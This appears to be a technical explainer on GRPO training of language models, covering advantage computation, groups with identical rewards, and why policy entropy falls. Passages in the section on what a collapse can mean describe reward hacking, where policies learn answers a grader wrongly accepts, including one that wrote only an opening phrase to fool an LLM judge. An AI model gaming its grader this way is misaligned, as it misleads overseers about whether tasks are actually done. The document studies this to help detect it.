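# Entropy Collapse and Vanishing Reward Variance in GRPO Training, and Whether They Signal a Grader Exploit

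## What does GRPO compute, and which two quantities collapse?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and the training step makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers use GRPO mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the result, as with maths problems that have a known answer or code that must pass tests. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from DeepSeek, introduced the method, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the workhorse of current RLVR training.

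Two quantities often shrink during a GRPO run. One is policy entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The other is the variance of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. It shrinks as more groups contain only answers with the same score, which give GRPO nothing to compare. Either quantity can fall toward zero because the model has learned the task, narrowed to a few stock answers, or found a kind of answer that the grader wrongly accepts, so an engineer can't tell from the drop alone which has happened. The arithmetic of a single training step explains why all three can cause it.

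### From a prompt to a set of advantages

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its weights. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At the start of each step, a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples $G$ complete answers to a prompt $q$. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ form the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16, and Bay and Yearick say 8 or 16 is conventional.

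The grader then turns each rollout $o_i$ into a reward $r_i$. It may be a program that compares final answers, a reward model (a network that developers have trained to score text), or a second language model acting as a judge. In the simplest and commonest case the reward is 1 for an answer the grader accepts and 0 for one it rejects. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

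Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

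Take a group of 8 rollouts of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, as they always do. Other splits work the same way:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Reward variance | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
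| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Rewards of 1 and −1, which *DAPO* uses, give exactly the same advantages, since the formula removes both the average and the scale.)

When all 8 rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does, so every advantage is 0. The same happens when all 8 are wrong. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward is a zero-advantage group. He and colleagues call this "advantage collapse", and Bay and Yearick call such groups "silent groups". The grader may well have scored all eight rollouts correctly, but their rewards give the policy no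 direction.

The quantity behind this is the within-group reward variance, the variance of the rewards for one prompt's rollouts in one step. For binary rewards with $k$ correct answers it is $k(G-k)/G^2$. It's more than a bookkeeping figure, because Bay and Yearick prove that its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$, sets the size of the update. Before clipping and any KL penalty, the step from one prompt equals

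$$\sigma \, (\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-})$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the same average for the wrong ones. At 8 rollouts $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct answer and 0 for a unanimous group. So the large advantage of 2.65 for a lone success doesn't mean a large update overall, since only one rollout in eight carries it.

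*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the coefficient then becomes $\sigma^2$. A prompt with one success in eight gets 66% of the coefficient of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, the coefficient is zero when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails.

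### From advantages to a new policy

Each token of each rollout contributes one term, $L_{i,t}$, and GRPO adjusts the weights to increase the average $\mathcal{J}$ of these terms:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

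The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the groups sampled for them. The two sums average over the $G$ rollouts and over the tokens of each rollout, where $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length and $t$ counts its tokens. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by $|o_i|$, because dividing by length penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. The remaining symbols are the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the clipping range $\varepsilon$, and the KL term with its weight $\beta$.

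The ratio compares the new policy with the frozen one on the token that the rollout actually contains:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

with $o_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. At the start of a step the two policies are identical and the ratio is 1. A positive advantage rewards pushing it up, and a negative one rewards pushing it down. Many setups make several updates from the same batch of rollouts (*DAPO* makes 16), and during those updates the policy drifts away from the one that produced the text.

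Clipping limits this drift. Once a token's ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ with a negative one, its gradient becomes zero. If the ratio has moved in the direction opposite to the advantage, the gradient remains, so clipping never blocks a correction. *DAPO* calculates the upper limits for two tokens with positive advantages, using the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that starts at probability 0.01 stops being pushed up once it passes 0.012, while the limit for one that starts at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

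The clipping limit applies afresh to each batch, so a token's probability can still change a lot over a run. At 20% per batch, it can rise from 0.01 to 0.9 in about 25 batches. If there is only one update per batch, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per batch, and the *GRPO Trainer* from Hugging Face, a widely used open implementation, does so by default.

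The last term is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it token by token as $x - \log x - 1$, with $x$ the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero where the two agree and positive elsewhere. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight $\beta$ of 0.04. Hugging Face's trainer now sets the weight to 0 by default, in line with common practice, and a zero-advantage group then contributes nothing at all to the update. (With the penalty on, it would still pull the policy back toward the reference.)

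*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains why many developers dropped the penalty term. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that text. A rule-based checker applies the same rule to all text, which removes this concern only if the rule is accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, reports that measured reward and true reward diverged from about step 250 under a deterministic logic checker.

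### What policy entropy measures

Nothing in the objective above mentions entropy. It's a property of the policy's next-token distribution. At position $t$ of a rollout the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid q, o_{<t}) \,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $a$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the policy hesitates evenly between two tokens, 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.056, about a twelfth as much, and it goes to 0 as one token approaches certainty. Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the tokens of a rollout, and then over rollouts and prompts; *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it this way.

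A policy can have a low average entropy per token and still make many choices over a rollout. For example, if every tenth token is an even two-way choice and all the others are certain, the average is 0.069 nats, but a 500-token rollout still contains fifty of those choices.

Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy to near zero during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it as a substantial drop to a very low level, with probability concentrated on a limited set of tokens. This definition sets no threshold, so researchers may disagree about whether a given drop is collapse or healthy sharpening. *DAPO* reports a serious case, in which entropy dropped quickly during the team's first runs with plain PPO or GRPO and some groups contained nearly identical responses. Low entropy does not imply correct answers, because on some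 prompts the probability may concentrate on mistaken reasoning, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*.

Entropy describes the text that the policy may produce, and an engineer can compute it without a grader. Reward variance describes the grades of that text and can be computed from the grades alone. Suppose the policy solves a problem by eight different methods and gets it right each time. Entropy is healthy, but reward variance is zero. Now suppose the policy writes the same 500-token solution every time, except that the last digit of the answer is equally likely to be the right digit or one wrong digit. Average entropy is about 0.0014 nats per token, which would look like collapse on any dashboard, but about half the answers are graded correct, so reward variance is close to its maximum.

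Hugging Face's trainer logs entropy as `entropy` and the fraction of samples in groups without reward variance as `frac_reward_zero_std`. It also logs `reward_std`, which can be misleading because it is the standard deviation over the whole batch. If half the prompts in a batch are always solved and the other half never are, `reward_std` is about 0.5 even though every group has zero advantage.

### What a collapse can mean

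He et al. find that all-wrong groups dominate early in training, when rewards are sparse. The lack of variance there mostly means that the prompts are too hard for the current model. It is harder to interpret groups whose responses have all come to earn the same high reward, or a policy whose entropy has fallen while its reward rose. Three explanations are possible.

**Ordinary convergence** means that the policy has learned the intended task on the training prompts and has little left to gain there. *DAPO* describes a plausible case. The model trained on maths problems with integer answers, which a program can compare with little room for error, and the share of prompts with all-correct groups kept rising. Accuracy on a separate test from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from near 0 to 50%. In such a case, zero-advantage groups are an expected result of learning the task,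 although they still waste computation.

**Mode collapse** means that the policy concentrates on a few answers or methods and loses others that would also work. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted how many of 128 held-out Python prompts a 3-billion-parameter model could solve in more than one way. The count fell from 73 before training to as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Mode collapse occurs with other algorithms too. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known data and found that PPO, GRPO and the simpler expert iteration all converged on one dominant style of output, amplified from the pretraining data. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that reward doesn't reveal the loss, because each surviving answer scores well on its own and the damage is visible only across many answers.

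A **grader exploit** is a kind of answer that the grader rewards although it fails the intended task. Learning to produce it is reward hacking, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines as optimising for what the grader accepts instead of the task itself. In a small GRPO experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), with 320 sampled responses per run, the grader's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Judged by reward alone, this run would look very successful. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the experiment shows that GRPO can make an existing exploit more common, but it provides little evidence about how a model finds one.

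More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A policy that solves every training prompt by a single method has converged and has also lost its alternatives. Mode collapse can also accompany an exploit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes such a run, in which a large language model graded a smaller one trained with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the policy ended up writing almost nothing except the opening phrase of a solution, such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. The causes can also differ between prompts, with some groups receiving identical rewards because the model solves the problem and others because the grader accepts the same empty answer. A batch average counts both kinds of group the same way.

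## When do all sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward?

With binary rewards, the chance that all sampled answers get the same reward depends on the group size $G$ and the prompt's pass rate $p$, the probability that the grader accepts one rollout from the current policy. The pass rate equals the share of correct answers only if the grader makes no mistakes. When the policy almost always passes or almost always fails a prompt, all answers get the same reward in most groups sampled for it, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

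### The arithmetic for binary rewards

A single reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. The variance within a group is slightly smaller on average, because GRPO measures it around the group's own mean $m$ instead of around $p$. For rewards of 0 and 1, the group's variance is $m(1-m)$. The average of $m$ is $p$ and the average of $m^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/G$, so the expected variance within a group is

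$$\mathbb{E}[m(1-m)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{G} = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

All $G$ rollouts pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two can't happen together, so the chance of a unanimous group is the sum:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*PATS* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives both formulas and cautions that real environments only approximate them. The second formula assumes that the rollouts are independent, which holds when the same frozen policy samples each one separately and the grader scores each one separately.

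| Pass rate $p$ | Expected variance, $G=8$ | Unanimous, $G=8$ | Unanimous, $G=16$ | Unanimous, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.219 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.079 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a pass rate of 0.95, the expected reward variance in a group of eight is 0.042, but no group can have that variance, since the smallest value above zero is 0.109. Instead, 66% of groups have no variance, and the rest, which mix passes and failures, average about 0.12. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a pass rate of 0.05. This distinction matters more because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every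 mixed group, whether one rollout passed or four did. The expected total is therefore proportional to the share of mixed groups, which can stay high while the expected variance falls.

Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, but hard prompts need very large ones. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) show in *Explorer-Zero* that the group size needed to keep the probability of unanimity below a fixed level grows roughly as $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing both passes and failures, and at 0.1% it needs 693. By symmetry, the same group sizes apply to prompts that the policy fails 1% or 0.1% of the time.

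### Why mean reward hides this

Batches with the same mean reward can differ widely in how many groups are unanimous, meaning that every answer in the group gets the same reward. Suppose the mean is 0.5 and each group has eight answers. If every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous and almost the whole batch provides a learning signal. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, 43% of groups are unanimous. If half have a pass rate of 1 and the other half 0, every group is unanimous and the batch provides no learning signal. The standard deviation of reward over the whole batch is also the same in all three cases.

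The mean reward does set a lower limit on the expected share of unanimous groups. The unanimity formula is convex in $p$ (it curves upward), so for a given mean, spreading the pass rates apart can only increase that share. With a mean reward of 0.9, at least 43% of groups of eight are unanimous on average, and the true share may be as high as 100%. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that a measured share is an average over tasks with different success rates. An engineer therefore can't work backward from it to one typical pass rate.

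Rising accuracy can also make useful groups less common. Ellison's team compares a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one whose pass rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. By the formula, the first prompt's chance of a unanimous group of eight falls from 66% to 17%. The second prompt's accuracy gain is more than twice as large, but its chance of a unanimous group rises from 1% to 51%.

### What the update contains when every advantage is zero

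When all the advantages in a group are zero, only the terms of the objective that don't involve the advantage affect the update. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a KL penalty, the group's objective reduces to $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the penalty's gradient is zero at first and grows as training on other prompts moves the policy away from the reference.

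Some developers also add an entropy bonus, a term that favours spread-out next-token probabilities. He and colleagues object that the bonus applies the same pressure regardless of the rewards. On a prompt that the policy always solves, either term can make the policy slightly less reliable, until a sampled answer fails and the reward gradient returns.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test on 190 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. Under GRPO, the reward signal on these problems vanished and the KL term dominated the update. Failing 512 times doesn't prove that the pass rate is zero, because a model that solves a prompt once in 500 tries on average has about a 36% chance of doing so. But in training, less than 2% of that prompt's groups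 of eight would contain both right and wrong answers, so it would behave almost like a prompt the model never solves.

If the objective includes neither term, the weights may still move a little, but only through the optimiser's momentum from earlier steps or its weight decay. By then, the group has used as much computing time as any other. When He and colleagues timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating answers and preparing inputs took over 96% of the computing time, while grading took 0.3%.

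### Partial credit and grading noise

Binary rewards make ties common because there are only two possible values. If the grader can give several values, a tie requires all $G$ rollouts to land on the same one. Liu and colleagues work this out for agents that carry out tasks with several steps. Their grader gives 1 for a finished task and otherwise the fraction of subtasks completed. When every rollout fails, binary rewards are certain to tie, whereas with subtask credit the probability of a tie is

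$$\sum_j q_j^{\,G}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that a failed rollout completes exactly $j$ subtasks. If failures are equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, a group of eight failures ties about once in 2,200 groups. But if 95% of failures complete nothing, it still ties 66% of the time. Partial credit helps only to the extent that failures differ in how far they get.

In Liu and colleagues' runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the share of rollouts with zero reward ended near 22% with subtask credit and 39% without. This result is encouraging but indirect, because it covers individual rollouts rather than tied groups. The two versions also trained on differently constructed tasks.

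A group whose rewards differ doesn't necessarily carry useful information. GRPO's formula removes the scale of the rewards, so if seven rollouts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the advantages are nearly the same as if seven had failed and one had succeeded. A fine-grained grader can therefore turn a trivial difference into a full-sized advantage. The small constant in the formula's denominator prevents this only when the spread of rewards is about as small as the constant.

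Grading mistakes can also give different rewards to answers that would otherwise tie. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers eight correct rollouts and a grader that flips each result independently. The probability that the group's rewards vary is 0.15 at an error rate of 2%, 0.34 at 5%, and 0.57 at 10%. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of about −2.5, and GRPO lowers the probability of a correct answer.

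### How often it happens in training

He and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) as the share of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below $10^{-6}$. With binary rewards and groups of eight, a group falls below that limit only when all eight rewards are identical. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead uses the share of prompts whose rewards vary. He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 maths problems for 500 steps. The average ACR ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion).

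The paper's introduction describes this as 28–45% of training batches in complete collapse, which matches the definition only if each batch holds a single group. The set-up leaves this unclear. One pass over 500 problems took 500 steps, which suggests one group per step, but the paper also mentions one problem per GPU on eight GPUs. It is safer to follow the definition and read the figures as shares of groups.

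Ellison and colleagues found higher rates with plain GRPO on larger and more varied problem sets. The table below gives the share of groups with identical rewards, calculated from the share of mixed groups they report.

| Training task | Model | Unanimous groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 maths problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45% | He and colleagues |
| 500 maths problems | Qwen2.5-14B | 28% | He and colleagues |
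| 500 short Python tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | He and colleagues |
| 17,398 maths problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 54% | Ellison and colleagues |
| 17,398 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 47% | Ellison and colleagues |
| 6,400 logic puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | Ellison and colleagues |
| 6,400 logic puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 57% | Ellison and colleagues |

Ellison and colleagues used 64 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. In an average step, 54% of the groups, or about 35 of the 64, gave no reward signal, so the model learned nothing from about 277 of the 512 answers.

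He et al. report surprisingly high rates of unanimous groups, given how they chose the problems. They selected 500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30–50% of the time. At those pass rates, the formula predicts that 1–6% of groups of eight will be unanimous. When they trained the same model with GRPO, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Pass rates during training must have been spread well beyond the 30–50% range. Training may have pushed pass rates toward 0% and 100%, or the original estimates may have been noisy. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

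**Does a high rate predict stagnation?** He and colleagues compared 245 training configurations, combining five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps correlated with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, at $r = -0.785$. Their fitted line is

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}_{100}$$

and it accounts for 62% of the variation in accuracy. An early rate of 50% instead of 20% thus goes with a final accuracy about 9 points lower.

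This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because small models fail more prompts outright and also end up with lower accuracy, so model size alone could produce much of it. The line also predicts single runs poorly. The 14-billion-parameter model had an average rate of 28%, for which the line predicts 43%, but the model reached 72.5%. This comparison is rough, because the 28% covers the whole run, not just the first 100 steps. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a similar correlation across training checkpoints, where a higher share of all-wrong problems goes with lower performance. The same caution applies, since a model that fails every attempt at more problems is weaker almost by definition.

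He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. As it rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the early ACR fell from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5, so a low ACR doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. More random sampling produced more mixed groups, partly by adding mistakes. The early ACR is a useful warning of wasted computation, but it doesn't establish that unanimous groups caused a poor result. Better evidence would come from changing only how GRPO treats these groups, as the paper tries to do by adding virtual reward samples.

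All-wrong groups outnumbered all-correct ones in that maths experiment. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026) call the extreme case a cold start in *BV-Blend*. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of eight and compared each proposed action with a reference action. A click earned more reward the closer it landed to the target, so click rewards varied widely. Actions such as pressing the back button or ending the task earned rewards close to 0 or 1.

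As training went on, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. In a mixed group of eight with binary rewards, the smallest possible advantage is 0.38 in magnitude. With graded rewards, a rollout close to its group's average can have an advantage near zero even if the group isn't tied, so the 48% isn't an exact count of tied groups. Hu and colleagues also plotted each group's mean reward against its standard deviation. The groups were widely scattered before training, but afterward they gathered around and below a standard deviation of 0.01, most densely where the mean reward was close to 1. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming more deterministic. The formula predicts the same crowding for any policy whose pass rates approach 1, whether it has learned the task or found answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

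## Why does policy entropy fall during training?

Policy entropy usually falls because the choices that earn above-average rewards tend to be ones the policy already finds likely. Reinforcing them makes them more likely and leaves less probability for the alternatives. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) turned this idea into a formula and fitted a curve that links entropy to accuracy. Later studies support the basic idea but disagree about how well the formula predicts actual changes in entropy and whether a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy.

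### The covariance formula

At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit $z_a$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

A training step changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. To find the effect on entropy, start with the derivative of entropy $H$ with respect to one logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)$$

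For a small step, the total change is roughly the sum of each derivative times the change in its logit. The average of $\log \pi_a$ under the policy is $-H$, so this sum is a negative covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

The training method determines $\Delta z_a$. GRPO is a form of policy gradient, which on average changes a logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_a$ is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the main result:

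$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a)$$

A shorter version, $-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log \pi_a, A_a)$, holds for natural policy gradient, a more compute-intensive method that developers rarely use on language models. The two versions always have the same sign when there are two tokens, but they can have opposite signs when there are three or more.

The derivation makes several assumptions:

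- Each token in each context has its own separate logit, so an update in one context leaves all others unchanged.
- The step is small and follows the exact average gradient, not an estimate from a few rollouts.
- The advantages average zero under the policy.
- Clipping plays no part, and the policy keeps reaching the same contexts as before.

Real models break the first assumption because all contexts share the same weights. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school maths problems. The model's entropy also fell substantially on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

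### A two-token example

Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2. Its entropy is 0.500 nats. If A leads to a correct answer, with reward 1, and B to a wrong one, with reward 0, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The advantages are (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 for A and (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2 for B.

Policy gradient changes A's logit by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the learning rate, and B's by 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 times the learning rate. With two tokens, the covariance is the product of their probabilities and the two differences between them:

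$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (\log 0.8 - \log 0.2) \times (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.177$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 (far larger than in real runs, to make the change visible), the formula predicts an entropy drop of 0.0177 nats. Computing the new probabilities exactly gives a drop of 0.0178 nats. If B is the correct token instead, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises.

| | Likely token A is correct | Unlikely token B is correct |
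|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage of B | −2 | 2 |
| Covariance | 0.177 | −0.177 |
| Probability of A after the step | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Entropy after the step | 0.483 | 0.518 |

The rise in the second case is temporary. If training keeps rewarding B, entropy peaks at 0.693 when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls toward zero as B's probability approaches 1. When only one token earns the reward, successful training ends in low entropy whichever token was more likely at the start.

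With a full vocabulary, the cut-off between likely and unlikely tokens depends on the whole distribution. *STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) proves that each position has a single cut-off probability, which lies above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position. Rewarding a sampled token lowers entropy if its probability is above the cut-off and raises entropy if it is below. When entropy at a position is under 0.69 nats, the cut-off is above 0.5, so only the policy's top choice can exceed it. Rewarding the top choice then lowers entropy, and rewarding any other token raises it.

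Penalties have the opposite effects to rewards, so penalising a likely token spreads probability out, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it further. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that entropy collapses when rewards for likely tokens and penalties for unlikely ones outweigh the other two kinds of update. Token-level measurements in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* fit this description. Under GRPO, the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it, and the net change approached zero as entropy levelled off.

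### Why likely tokens earn higher advantages

For entropy to fall through this mechanism, likely tokens must tend to receive higher advantages, not just be sampled more often. Luo and colleagues prove that if the advantage doesn't depend on which token the policy picked, the average first-order effect on entropy is exactly zero. The policy samples unlikely tokens less often, but each one changes entropy more when it is sampled, and the two differences cancel.

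A model's more probable answers tend to earn higher rewards if its confidence is a reasonable guide to what the grader will accept. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. After GRPO training, both kinds of answer were more probable and the gap between them was smaller.

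Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. It was large at first, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower but still positive level. It was also larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence is more reliable. A few tokens had extreme values. At the first step, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

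Luo and colleagues add that the process reinforces itself. As entropy falls, the policy samples fewer unlikely tokens, so training has fewer chances to reward them and raise entropy again.

The advantage in the formula is computed from the grader's reward, whether or not the answer deserved that reward. If the grader wrongly accepts an answer the policy already favours, reinforcing that answer lowers entropy just as reinforcing a correct one would.

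### How well the formula predicts real runs

Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate with the actual entropy changes in standard GRPO runs on three Qwen models. The correlation was between roughly 0 and 0.05, which makes the estimate almost useless as a forecast. They attribute this to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which also takes into account clipping and the entropy of each context, had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.42 with the actual changes. Even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

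The close match that Cui and colleagues report doesn't necessarily contradict this poor result, because their test was easier to pass. They compared the overall shapes of the curves for the covariance and the fall in entropy. Both curves start high and then decline, so they would look alike even if the covariance were a poor predictor of the change in entropy at any particular step. They also treated each whole answer as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length, so they didn't test the token-level formula directly. Together, the two studies suggest that the covariance explains the general direction of entropy better than its step-by-step movement.

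*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) raises a different objection. It finds that entropy clearly interacts with clipping, which the covariance formula omits, and concludes that its observations contradict the formula's prediction. Clipping can change how fast entropy moves and whether it rises or falls, but it can't be the only cause of collapse, because entropy also falls in runs with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect.

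Groups with identical rewards can't be the main cause either. Cui and colleagues discarded every prompt whose eight answers were all correct or all wrong, and entropy still fell to near zero.

### Positive advantages and repeated updates

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports the clearest experiments on what speeds up the fall. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, varying one part of the training at a time. Some runs made one, two or four weight updates from each batch of rollouts, with the usual clipping range of 0.2. Other runs used either only tokens with non-negative advantages or only tokens with non-positive advantages. Accuracy in the table is the average over five maths benchmarks, with 64 sampled answers per problem.

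| Training | Entropy after training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Before training, the model's entropy was about 0.37. Training only on non-negative advantages produced the lowest final entropy of any method in the study, but standard GRPO with four updates ended almost as low. Training only on non-positive advantages raised entropy to more than twice its starting level, while the model, which started at 20.4% accuracy, still learned. Hao and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed quickly with only positive samples and stayed high with only negative ones.

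Both studies explain the contrast by noting that the policy mostly samples likely tokens, so rewarding those tokens concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out. This explanation is incomplete, because adding the same constant to every advantage for a prompt doesn't change the average policy gradient. With binary rewards, rewarding only the correct answers therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as penalising only the wrong ones.

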